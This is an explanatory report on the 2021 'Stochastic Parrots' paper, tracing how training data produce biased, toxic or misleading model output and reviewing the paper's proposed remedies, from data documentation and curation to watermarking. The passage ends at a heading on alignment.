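# What the harms in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper imply for AI safeguards and alignment

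## What the Stochastic Parrots paper said, and how its title is now used

The phrase "stochastic parrot" describes a language model as a machine that puts words together by probability without reference to what they mean. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) coined it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the costs and harms of building ever larger language models. Although the paper warned of dangers, some people now use the phrase to argue that one kind of danger cannot arise. They reason that a parrot has no aims of its own, so there is nothing in it to align (alignment is the effort to make AI systems do, or aim at, what people want).

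Whether that is a misreading depends on what the authors were describing, and the language models of 2020 differed a good deal from the ones most people have used since.

### What a language model was in 2020

A language model is a system that learns to predict text from example text, called its training data. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, where a piece may be a character, a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Some models instead learn to fill a gap using the text on both sides of it.

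Claude Shannon proposed the idea of language models in 1949, and the first working versions came in the early 1980s. For decades they ran out of users' sight, as components of larger systems. A speech recogniser might produce two possible transcriptions that sound alike, for example, and the language model would score how likely each was as a string of English. In January 2022, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Lynch, 2022), a write-up of a talk by Bender, still listed the uses of language models as translation, speech recognition, information retrieval and tagging. The same models can also generate text. Bender's slides for a 2023 talk, on her University of Washington site, describe this as turning a ranking system inside out, so that people ask what word comes next instead of which string is more plausible. Software picks a next piece according to the model's probabilities, adds it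 to the text and repeats.

Older language models predicted each word from the words just before it, usually five or fewer. By 2020, newer models used the transformer, a neural network design that takes in a much longer stretch of text and can produce output that stays coherent over several paragraphs. The models had also grown, as Bender and colleagues showed in a table. BERT, a Google model from 2019, had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text, while OpenAI's GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes.

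In late 2020, a GPT-3 user typed the beginning of a text and the model continued it. The Stochastic Parrots paper reproduces an example from a study of extremism by McGuffie and Newhouse. Given a prompt about a Russian mercenary group, GPT-3 continued in question-and-answer form and produced a long paragraph on the group's leader, including a year of birth, a seat in parliament and a series of commands in Chechnya and Abkhazia. A reader can't tell from the paragraph which of these details are true. McGuffie and Newhouse reported that all their examples came from a first or second attempt. A GPT-3 bot also posted on Reddit that autumn. The newest models could summarise a text or answer questions about it when given few or no examples. But ChatGPT did not exist yet, and most people had never typed anything into a language model.

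ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, also went through post-training, which the original GPT-3 did not. Post-training comes after the prediction stage and changes how a model responds. For instance, people write sample answers for the model to imitate, or they rate its answers and developers adjust the model towards the kind that the raters preferred. Bender has drawn attention to this human labour, pointing out in an interview, El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), that companies hired people to write dialogues and possible replies. In 2020 developers did often train a finished model further, but mostly for a narrow task such as sorting texts into categories. The paper therefore describes text predictors, and it is fair to ask whether its description still fits a system that developers have gone on to train as an assistant.

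### The paper and the parrot

Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, were joint first authors. Their co-authors were Angelina McMillan-Major, also of the University of Washington, and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym of Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead at Google. In slides for a later talk, also called *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credits three more collaborators, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it, and she refused to do so without further discussion. In December 2020 the company told her that it accepted her resignation, which she called a firing. The authors presented the paper the following March at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and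 transparency, held online that year. The earliest entry in Bender's list of press coverage, on the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page, dates from 3 December 2020, three months before the conference, so many readers must have heard of the dispute before they could read the paper.

Bender and colleagues first discuss the energy and money that large models consume, the biases in training data too big for anyone to document, and the research effort that goes into beating tests of language understanding. They then define a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how those forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". After this definition, they turn to the harms that follow when such text reaches people.

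Most of the argument around that sentence concerns readers. When two people talk, each has something to get across, which "Stochastic Parrots" calls a communicative intent. Each also keeps track of what the other knows and believes, and both rely on common ground that they know they share. They leave much of what they mean unsaid, and the listener works it out. People interpret writing by strangers in the same way, using a partial picture they form of the writer. They also do this when the text comes from a model, and they find a purpose behind the words although nobody had one. "Stochastic Parrots" describes coherence as "in the eye of the beholder". The purpose or meaning that a reader supplies in such a case may be called imputed intent.

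"Stochastic Parrots" says that a language model produces text without communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. The claim about a world model can be tested by experiment, and some evidence has since emerged against it. Researchers trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, found a representation of the board inside it, and showed that altering this representation changed the predicted moves to match. One toy system doesn't settle the matter for chatbots, but it does show that a system trained only to predict the next item can still have a model of something. Neither finding shows that the system means anything by its moves, so the claim about intent has to be judged separately.

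The word "parrot" also suggests that a system only repeats what it has heard, which the definition does not say. A system that stitches forms together can produce sentences nobody has written before. People therefore tend to overestimate what an original sentence, or a new solution to a problem, refutes. Such examples are evidence against mere repetition, and perhaps against "haphazardly", but they leave open whether anyone meant anything by the output.

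A footnote in "Stochastic Parrots" discusses a case that bears on post-training, in which a developer places a language model inside a larger system that steers its output towards a certain style or topic. The authors say the output still has no communicative intent, and they propose testing for intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output. This test is surprising in a passage about meaning, since an organisation's accountability is a social fact that can't be found by examining the model. It suggests that the authors were less concerned with what happens inside the model than with fluent text that nobody is accountable for.

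### Form and meaning

The 2021 paper's claim that a model works without meaning relies on an argument Bender made the year before with Alexander Koller, a linguist at Saarland University. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, which they write as M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. They define understanding as recovering i when given e.

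In their example, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in his place. Small talk goes well. When the remaining islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because replies like that followed similar messages in the past. She is satisfied, but she has supplied whatever sense the octopus's replies make. When a bear attacks and she begs for help making a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

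The argument behind the story is that training data contain only expressions, while meaning is the pairing of expressions with intents, so no amount of the data can teach a system that pairing. Bender and Koller argue this on theoretical grounds, though they also cite experiments. In one, BERT had done remarkably well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance once researchers added examples that stopped particular words from revealing the answer. In December 2019, they also entered the bear emergency into a public demo of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

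The experiments are now weak evidence about present systems, which answer that sort of question easily. The theoretical argument is less easily outdated, but it applies to language models as Bender and Koller define them, which are systems trained *only* on predicting strings. They allow that such models may become components of something that does understand. The 2020 argument does not settle whether training on human ratings makes a difference. A critic can say that ratings add some trace of what people wanted from an answer, which raw text lacks, and a defender can reply that a rating is one more signal about which forms to produce.

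### The phrase on its own

People soon used the phrase "stochastic parrot" without mentioning the paper. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender's press list records that by January 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* was discussing the phrase as a name for AI "that sounds a bit less intelligent". Newspapers usually explain it in terms of the machine rather than the reader. El Español, for example, introduces it as the idea that a chatbot has learned to repeat whatever is most probable and understands nothing of it. Bender discusses the reader who imagines a mind behind the text only later in the interview. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender herself says the phrase helps "to make vivid" the point that these systems do not understand.

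Some people use the phrase "stochastic parrot" with more of an argument behind it than others. David Manheim, a researcher quoted in Singal's *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, complained that people repeat it without working out what the argument is. He later wrote a paper that sorts the possible arguments and identifies the valid ones. People who like the metaphor make a similar complaint. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, describe an "epistemic dismissal" that invokes the parrot to counter hype. They want critics to use the metaphor with mechanistic precision, specifying what people lose when they hand thinking over to a model and who is harmed. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an interview about the metaphor's short history, Bender, Costello and colleagues discuss how careless metaphors can hide harms. The parrot metaphor could do the same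 if people use it carelessly.

Other writers still use the phrase to raise the paper's concerns. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, applies it to agents, meaning systems that carry out several steps on their own and write and run code. He grants that agents work better than their predecessors but sees more reason for concern. He argues that several models feeding one another form a "stochastic flock", in which bias and the false attribution of a mind get worse and there is still nobody to hold accountable.

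The puzzle arises when people infer from "the model is a stochastic parrot" that "there is nothing to align" or that "safety work is pointless". This report calls that inference the dismissal. The paper's title, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", counts against it, but Bender's own position complicates that objection. She told El Español that the people who warn that AI will kill everyone and the people who promise that it will solve everything are telling the same story, a fantasy of all-powerful machines that helps to sell the product. Someone who uses the phrase to dismiss the risk of a machine takeover can therefore claim her partial support. Bender also returned to the paper this year in an *IEEE Spectrum* interview of 30 June, which her University of Washington page lists under the headline "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'".

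Do the harms that Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell described call for control over what language models do, or for society to act on the data, the companies or the decision to build such models at all? And is the dismissal a misreading of their paper, or does it follow from what they wrote about a system that means nothing by its words?

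## How the paper traces harm from training data to people

Bender and colleagues trace most of the harms they describe back to people writing on the internet, where some write far more than others. Programs called crawlers follow links and copy some of that writing, and developers filter what they collect. The model learns which words tend to occur together in the remaining text. Its output then reaches readers or feeds into decisions about people who never see it. If any of these harms required the model to want something, it would do so at one of these steps.

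### From the web to the training set

Bender and colleagues argue that even a very large sample of the web overrepresents people whose views already dominate, because each stage of collection favours them. Younger people and people in developed countries have more access to the internet, so they write more of it. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 Pew survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Those figures describe the people who chose the pages, who may differ from the people who wrote them. Women and girls are also a minority of Wikipedia's writers, at between 8.8% and 15% in surveys.

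Harassment narrows the group further. Bender and colleagues cite research documenting several cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left up the accounts that sent the threats. People who feel unwelcome on the big sites may set up their own, but crawlers are less likely to find those. For example, some older adults in the US and UK blog about age discrimination, and a crawler that follows links will tend to miss blogs that few sites link to.

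Developers then filter the crawled text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) to pick out the pages most similar to GPT-2's training data, which carried the choices of Reddit's users into a much larger collection. The filter reportedly removed a lot of unintelligible text, but nobody measured what else it removed. The makers of another collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex and a handful of them racial slurs or white supremacist terms. Bender and colleagues point out that banning gay slang like "twink" also removes pages that LGBTQ people wrote for each other. A model trained on the remaining pages sees less of the text in which people reclaim a slur or describe themselves favourably. The makers presumably wanted cleaner data, but their list made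 this problem worse, which is one reason the paper prefers curating data to filtering it afterwards.

A training set also ends at a fixed date, while social views keep changing. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and created or updated articles about earlier ones. A model trained before that work would reproduce the older coverage. Bender and colleagues call this risk "value-lock", and they doubt that even large companies can afford to retrain often enough to avoid it. Movements that the press ignores, or reports only when they turn violent, may never appear in the data in a recognisable form.

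The evidence for this account comes from separate studies of its individual steps. No study that the paper cites traces a change in who writes the training text through to a change in what a model produces, so I would say only that the paper makes a good case for the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size.

 

### From the training set to the output

Training makes a language model more likely to reproduce what its data contain, including the associations in them. For instance, texts about mental illness mention gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction disproportionately often. Researchers found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Several models were also more biased against people in two disadvantaged groups than their bias against each group separately would predict.

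Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how easily language models of the time produced abusive text. They scored sentences from an open imitation of GPT-2's training set with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is "toxic", meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all, cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 77,000 of the prompts scored below 0.5, which the study counts as non-toxic. They then had GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of CTRL continue each prompt 25 times, adding up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) each time.

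Given a non-toxic prompt, the models had a 0.44 to 0.60 probability of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, with GPT-3 at 0.50. Toxic prompts raised the range to 0.82 to 0.90. Even without a prompt, every model could be expected to produce something toxic within 100 attempts.

If every attempt carried the same risk, a probability of 0.50 over 25 attempts would mean a little under a 3% chance of toxic output on each one. Half of the original sentences scored as toxic, but only about 22,000 of the prompts did, so at least a third of the non-toxic prompts must be the opening halves of toxic sentences. A system that predicts web text well would be expected to finish some of these abusively. The classifier also makes errors, and it tends to overrate the toxicity of sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 of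 GPT-2's outputs themselves, they agreed with the classifier 80% of the time.

The same study has better evidence on where the abuse comes from. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web pages, and its probability of producing a toxic continuation after a non-toxic prompt fell from 0.48 to 0.23. When they used toxic pages instead, it rose to 0.77. Only the text changed, not the model or the training objective, so the experiment tests how training text affects output. Blocking a list of bad words lowered the probability only to 0.43. A method that uses a classifier to steer the model's internal state as it writes had the lowest figure, 0.17. But it took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, and the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt for it, which in itself gives a toxic one fewer chances to appear.

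Gehman and colleagues also examined GPT-2's training data. They found at least 272,000 documents from news sites of low or mixed reliability, and at least 63,000 that people had shared on banned or quarantined subreddits (topic communities that Reddit has closed or restricted). Bender and her co-authors shorten these descriptions to "unreliable" sites and "banned" subreddits. The training set held about 8 million documents, so the two groups make up roughly 3% and 1% of it. Both figures are lower bounds, because the researchers could trace only the documents that also appeared in an open imitation of the training set.

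The models date from 2018 to 2020 and had no post-training, so the figures don't show how often a current assistant produces abuse. But measuring such harms is still difficult. Bender and colleagues note that an audit for bias has to start from a list of groups to check, and that researchers usually take the list from American law. Men and women also differ significantly in what they regard as sexual harassment online, so any automatic test for it will match some people's judgments and contradict others'.

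### Biased and abusive text

Subtle bias is hard to filter because it can be expressed without rude words. A text can mention "women doctors" as if doctors were otherwise men, or call a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum", which treats the sexism as normal and the woman as childish. A model trained on such text will reproduce these patterns, and may amplify them, simply by learning which phrases are more common. Bender and colleagues describe two ways this hurts people. Readers in the stereotyped group face repeated small slights and the known psychological effects of being reminded of a stereotype about themselves. Other readers pick up the stereotype, or have an existing one reinforced, and go on to discriminate, perhaps without noticing.

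Overt abuse does similar but more acute damage. Slurs and threats distress the people they target and reinforce racist or sexist beliefs that can lead to violence. They can also harm the reputation of whoever readers think wrote them. Models sometimes produced toxic text from prompts that contained no abuse, so users can get abuse without wanting it.

Bender and colleagues say these risks arise "precisely because" people read text as the words of someone accountable for it. This seems too strong for bias and abuse. The authors acknowledge that the text may be labeled as AI-generated, and a slur can hurt a reader who knows that no person wrote it. Believing that a person wrote the text probably makes the injury worse, and the damage to reputations depends on that belief, but much of the harm would remain without it.

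Biased or abusive output can also become training data. People post it online, crawlers collect it, and the next model trains on text in which stereotypes are a little more common than in human writing alone. Bender and colleagues predict this loop but do not measure it. It requires only that people publish model output and that developers keep collecting web text without separating out that output.

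### Hidden decisions and leaked data

A language model can do harm without showing anyone the text it generates. Developers also use models, or the numerical representations of words taken from them, as parts of classifiers. If a company builds a program on top of a language model to sort job applications, associations that the model learned from the web may lower some applicants' scores. Bender and colleagues distinguish "allocational" harm, in which a system's decisions deprive people of something such as a job, from "reputational" harm, in which people suffer from how the system represents them. They consider bias in classifiers especially pernicious because neither the program's user nor the people it sorts can see it. Search systems can cause similar harm when they add related terms to a query and those terms reflect a hostile stereotype.

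In the job example, there is no text for a reader to misinterpret, so the discussion of meaning and communicative intent doesn't apply. The applicant loses the job however much the model understands, so even someone who fully accepts the parrot description has good reason to check what the classifier does.

Bender and colleagues say explicitly that the risk of leaking personal data also doesn't depend on how coherent the text seems. Very large models fit their training data closely, and researchers have shown that people can prompt them into producing personal information from it. Larger models were more vulnerable to this than smaller ones. Even if the information was already public, gathering it into a model gives people another way to find it. Someone is usually trying to extract the data on purpose, but the model only has to have memorised it. Bender and colleagues add that users might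 search a model for "dangerous knowledge", such as tax avoidance advice. Such a user knows that the answer is synthetic and unreliable, and treats it as a clue to what the training data contain.

### Text that readers take for someone's words

With propaganda and mistranslation, the harm does depend on readers assuming that someone meant what the text says. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, assessed whether extremists could use GPT-3 to spread their ideology and recruit. They found it significantly better than GPT-2 at generating extremist text, including text in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. Bender and colleagues describe how a recruiter could, with little effort, fill a message board with generated posts so that a visitor feels surrounded by like-minded people. This harms those who join and, probably more severely,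 the victims of any violence they commit.

The recruiter in this example has the malicious intent, but the plan works only if the model produces plausible posts on demand and visitors believe that people wrote them. If visitors knew that no real people were posting, the board would lose most of its appeal. Generated term papers and social media bots also depend on readers believing that a person wrote the text. McGuffie and Newhouse thought OpenAI's preventive measures were strong and that the significant risk came from unregulated copies of the technology, which suggests that much depends on who controls access to a model. Their evidence concerns the text GPT-3 could write and doesn't show that anyone joined an extremist group because of it.

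Mistranslation differs because the original text has an author who meant something by it. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Machine translation turned this into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The readers assumed that he meant what the translation said. "Stochastic Parrots" uses this case as an example of how people trust a translation more when it reads smoothly, even if it is wrong. Clumsy phrasing warns readers that a translation may be wrong, and a large language model could remove that warning over whole paragraphs. The arrest involved only a short phrase, so it shows the harm a fluent mistranslation can do, but the claim about longer passages remains a prediction.

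The writer in that case meant a greeting, and the translation system produced hostile words without hostile intent. The police inferred a threat that nobody had intended. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender says that readers attribute intention to text by reflex. If she is right, a reader can know that a text is synthetic and still respond as if someone meant it, which matters a great deal for chatbots.

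The way people talk about such systems can also hide who is responsible. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to language that treats an automated system as an agent, because this obscures the actions of the people who build and use the system. In the case of the arrest, saying that "the software mistook a greeting for a threat" leaves out the company that offered the translation and the officers who acted on it.

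### Costs that better output would not remove

A language model can use a great deal of electricity even if its text is flawless. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate by Strubell and others that training one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That figure includes an automated search through many possible designs, so it greatly exceeds the emissions from an ordinary training run at the time. A single training run of BERT's smaller version used about as much energy as a flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues also expected that running models in wide commercial use might eventually take more energy than training them.

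"Stochastic Parrots" also questions whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan to bear the environmental harm of English language models when nobody builds similar models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Changing an English model's output would not help them.

Bender and colleagues also cite an estimate that using automated design search to gain 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, added about $150,000 in computing costs for English-to-German translation. Researchers without such budgets cannot compete, and languages without rich sponsors fall further behind.

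The third concern in "Stochastic Parrots" is that researchers were spending their time on beating tests of language understanding when they could have been studying meaning directly or building tools from smaller, better documented data sets. In its sample of papers from three leading computational linguistics conferences since 2018, about 26% cited BERT. This argument is easier to dispute than the one about energy because it assumes that the effort would have achieved more elsewhere, and nobody can run that comparison.

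The 2021 list of costs does not include the labour of the people who make these systems presentable. Bender has since taken this up. *Media*, her list of articles and interviews, includes a July 2025 book excerpt called "The hidden labor that makes AI work", and El País reports the book's argument that AI is less automatic than it looks because it depends on thousands of remote workers. Labour differs from electricity in that making a model's output less harmful can require more of it, because post-training relies on such workers.

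## What the paper asks developers to do

Most of the advice in "Stochastic Parrots" concerns the period before anyone assembles a data set or trains a model. Bender and colleagues want careful planning at that stage because people already committed to a project are less likely to change course when they see evidence of possible harm.

### Deciding whether to build

"Stochastic Parrots" asks researchers to consider how much energy and money a line of work will take before they choose it. They should report how long training took and how much the result depended on trying out different settings, so that others can judge what repeating the work would take. Models should also be judged partly on efficiency. In a sample of papers from three conferences in 2018 and 2019, most claimed better accuracy as their only main contribution, and none claimed better efficiency. Researchers should also count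 the energy a model uses after training. A translation service with millions of daily users might do better with a model that takes a lot of energy to train but little to run.

Weighing a model's downsides only makes sense if researchers might decide not to build it. Bender and colleagues discuss automatic captions, which help deaf people and had improved partly because language models grew. They argue that the largest models are too slow for live captions anyway, and that larger models may not be the only way to improve captions. This is reasonable, but captions are an easy case for their argument because the largest models suit them badly. People now claim many more benefits for large models.

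"Stochastic Parrots" advocates "backing off" from ever larger models but does not call for a ban. Its conclusion asks researchers to weigh the risks "while pursuing this research direction". The paper gives no rule for how much benefit would justify how much harm, but it insists on asking who receives each, since the people harmed are often not the ones who benefit.

### Collecting only what one can document

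"Stochastic Parrots" asks developers to budget for documentation at the start and collect no more text than that budget covers. A team that can afford to document a million pages would stop at a million, even if it could collect a billion. Developers who collect too much text for anyone to describe afterwards incur what the paper calls "documentation debt". The documentation should record where the text came from, why the developers chose it, what they intend the model for and whom its errors could hurt. The paper recommends three existing templates, data statements, datasheets and model cards, which come from earlier papers led by Bender, Gebru and Mitchell respectively.

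*Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) illustrates what documentation can reveal. It provides a belated datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books that developers had used to train BERT and OpenAI's GPT models, and reports that many of the books had copyright restrictions that should have kept them out of the collection.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap, Mitchell and colleagues documented the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, whose makers discarded pages containing "bad" words. The largest single source was Google's patent site, where some of the English came from machine translation. About half the pages in a sample came from servers in the United States, and India, with the second-largest English-speaking population, had 3.4% as many. These findings show that researchers can learn a good deal about 365 million documents after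 the fact, which somewhat weakens the claim that such collections are too large to document later. But Dodge and colleagues relied on samples and automatic tools, and they note that information about a text's authors is often unavailable.

Developers have not generally adopted the rule. The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* still describes the origin of training data as often "complex, layered, and opaque".

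### Choosing text instead of weeding it

Bender and colleagues describe curation as "a thoughtful process of deciding what to put in", in contrast to collecting everything and then trying to remove the bad parts. Curators would seek material from communities that write little online, for example by recording oral histories. Some educators do this because written sources overrepresent colonial views. The authors also praise Masakhane, a project that develops machine translation for African languages with the people concerned and without amassing terabytes of text.

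"Stochastic Parrots" predicted harm from C4's word list, and Dodge and colleagues tested that prediction by comparing C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed about 8% of the documents but a fifth of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a forbidden word. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine, law or politics. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect labels came from a model trained on tweets, so the exact figures for web pages are uncertain, but the gap is very large.

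Dropping the list would not have fixed much, though. African American English made up 0.07% of C4's documents after filtering, which implies only about 0.11% before, so the crawl had collected very little of it to begin with. This supports curation better than the removal rates do, because changing a filter cannot restore text that nobody collected.

It is less clear how much curation would improve a model. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" or "Arab". The share of positive words was 7.5 percentage points lower for "Arab" than for "Jewish" in C4 as a whole, 4.5 points lower in its *New York Times* articles and no lower in its Al Jazeera articles. Choosing sources therefore changes the bias in the data. They did not test whether this also changes a model's bias, although Gehman and colleagues changed GPT-2's output by training it further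 on different text. Dodge and colleagues also thought it would be very hard to control many biases at once by picking websites.

Developers can now choose sources on a large scale. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) introduced eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. But its makers chose text by licence, which does not in itself help underrepresented groups, and they still filter out toxic text and personal information. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that training is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. The finding covers performance, not harm, but if low-quality text does little damage to performance, developers have one less commercial reason to curate.

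Newer filters have similar problems. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters for training data, including C4's word list, and three guardrails, which check text while a model is in use. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text in a set of 500 sentences. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% is not a general error rate, and two people can't represent everyone's judgment. The filters also missed things that the guardrails caught, such as private information. Filtering can therefore remove too much and too little at once, roughly as the 2021 paper predicted.

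### Imagining failure and consulting the people affected

A pre-mortem is a meeting at which a team imagines that its project has already failed. In the procedure Klein (2007) describes in *Performing a Project Premortem*, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, everyone privately writes down reasons, and each person in turn reads one out until all are recorded. The project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In a session about software for military planners, a man who had said nothing at a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

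Klein cites research from 1989 in which imagining that an event had already happened made people 30% better at identifying reasons for outcomes. The research didn't test whether the exercise makes projects safer, and his other evidence is anecdotal. But the exercise takes little effort. A team building a translation system could imagine that police had arrested a user over a mistranslated greeting, then work out how that might have happened. Bender and colleagues add that pre-mortems could get researchers into the habit of evaluating worst-case performance as well as averages and hand-picked successes.

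Value sensitive design is a set of methods for finding out whom a technology will affect and what those people care about, and for designing with those values in mind. It distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use the system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by other people's use of it. With a program that sorts job applications, the recruiter is a direct stakeholder and the applicant an indirect one. Designers might write scenarios about the program's long-term effects, or convene a panel of people who have been through automated hiring. They might learn that applicants want a way to contest a rejection, which they could not have learned from an accuracy score. In the captioning case, the authors note that Deaf communities in some contexts prefer human captioning plus a sign language interpreter. These methods are better at revealing disagreements between stakeholders than at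 settling them, and a company can consult stakeholders and still build what it had planned.

### Watermarks and regulation

If large language models prove essential for speech recognition, Bender and colleagues suggest treating them as a dual-use technology, with both beneficial and harmful applications. They ask whether developers could watermark synthetic text to make it detectable. In one later design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in two before each word, then nudges the model towards one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the words from the favoured halves, which make up about half of ordinary text and clearly more of watermarked text. Speech recognition could continue as before, because it uses the model only to score transcriptions.

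A moderator could use a watermark to find generated posts on an extremist message board. The watermark would not help if a recruiter used a model without one, such as the unregulated copies that worried McGuffie and Newhouse. Heavy rewording can also weaken a watermark.

The paper discusses law only in one question, whether policy could "effectively regulate" the use of such models. In a statement on the website of Gebru's research institute (DAIR, 2023), the authors demand regulation outright and list watermarking among their 2021 proposals. The paper's own wording was more tentative on both.

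### The bright line

"Stochastic Parrots" makes its strongest demand in its last paragraph. It warns that applications meant to mimic people believably could cause extreme harm, and it calls work on synthetic human behavior "a bright line in ethical AI development". The rest of the sentence sets a condition rather than the absolute ban that "bright line" usually implies. Developers must understand and model the downstream effects "in order to block foreseeable harm".

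Under the recommendations in "Stochastic Parrots", a company that wants to offer a chatbot that talks like a friend would first have to work out how people might come to trust it and what could happen to them, or to others, if they acted on its advice. The company would then have to prevent the harms it could foresee, whether or not the chatbot means anything by its words. "Stochastic Parrots" also asks developers to choose uses concrete enough for affected communities to help with the design. A general-purpose assistant would have trouble meeting that condition, since nobody can list everything people will do with it. Elsewhere the paper accepts that developers cannot explore every use and asks them to study the likely ones, so how strict the requirement is depends a great deal on what counts as foreseeable.

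### Doubts about auditing and steering

Bender and colleagues call demonstrations of bias "extremely valuable" but say audits cannot find every risk, because auditors rely on error-prone toxicity classifiers and check only the groups they thought to list. They also argue that building a system to verify a model's "safety" involves political choices. For example, the #MeToo movement changed what many people regard as sexually inappropriate. A classifier has to follow some definition, so a developer who keeps the old one is also making a political choice.

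This is a good objection to certifying a model as "safe" without saying by whose standard. It does not rule out measurement, since "Stochastic Parrots" itself relies on toxicity scores from Gehman and colleagues as evidence. The paper asks researchers to measure in relation to particular social contexts and the perspectives of marginalised people.

"Stochastic Parrots" denies, in footnote 22, that a model has communicative intent when a larger system steers its output. The work cited there is about sensational headlines, news comments and a social chatbot, not safety. The footnote's claim is about meaning and leaves open whether steering reduces harm. For example, a developer could steer a model away from slurs without giving it any intent.

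"Stochastic Parrots" also suggests that developers could "perhaps" keep a trained model up to date with changing social views by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on a smaller set of text. They would need to curate that text well and be able to check the result. In slides from September 2021, Bender and colleagues cite Solaiman and Dennison's work on adapting language models with "values-targeted" data sets as a "partial proof of concept".

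### Where the remedies act

| Where it acts | Remedy | How firmly the authors put it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to build | Weigh costs, hold a pre-mortem, consult the people affected | Recommendation, though pre-mortems only "may" help |
| The data | Document everything collected, choose sources deliberately | Recommendation |
| The model's behaviour | Fine-tune on curated text, evaluate worst cases | "Perhaps" for fine-tuning, a footnote for worst cases |
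| The release | State suitable uses, watermark output | Recommendation for stating uses, question for watermarks |
| The law | Regulate use | Question |

The paper calls for safeguards but places most of them before or around the model. This may be partly because developers in 2020 had less experience training models to behave differently. But the authors knew about steering and fine-tuning, and one of their main reasons for acting early, the energy used in training, would apply whatever methods were available.

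## Whether preventing these harms is a form of alignment

A developer who stops a language model from insulting people has made it safer, but whether the developer has also aligned it depends on what "alignment" means. Behavioural alignment means making a system's outputs and actions fit intended standards, whatever goes on inside the system. Goal alignment means making the system's own aims fit what people want, and only this kind assumes that the system has aims. Researchers had both ideas by 2018, under various names.

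### Aims and behaviour

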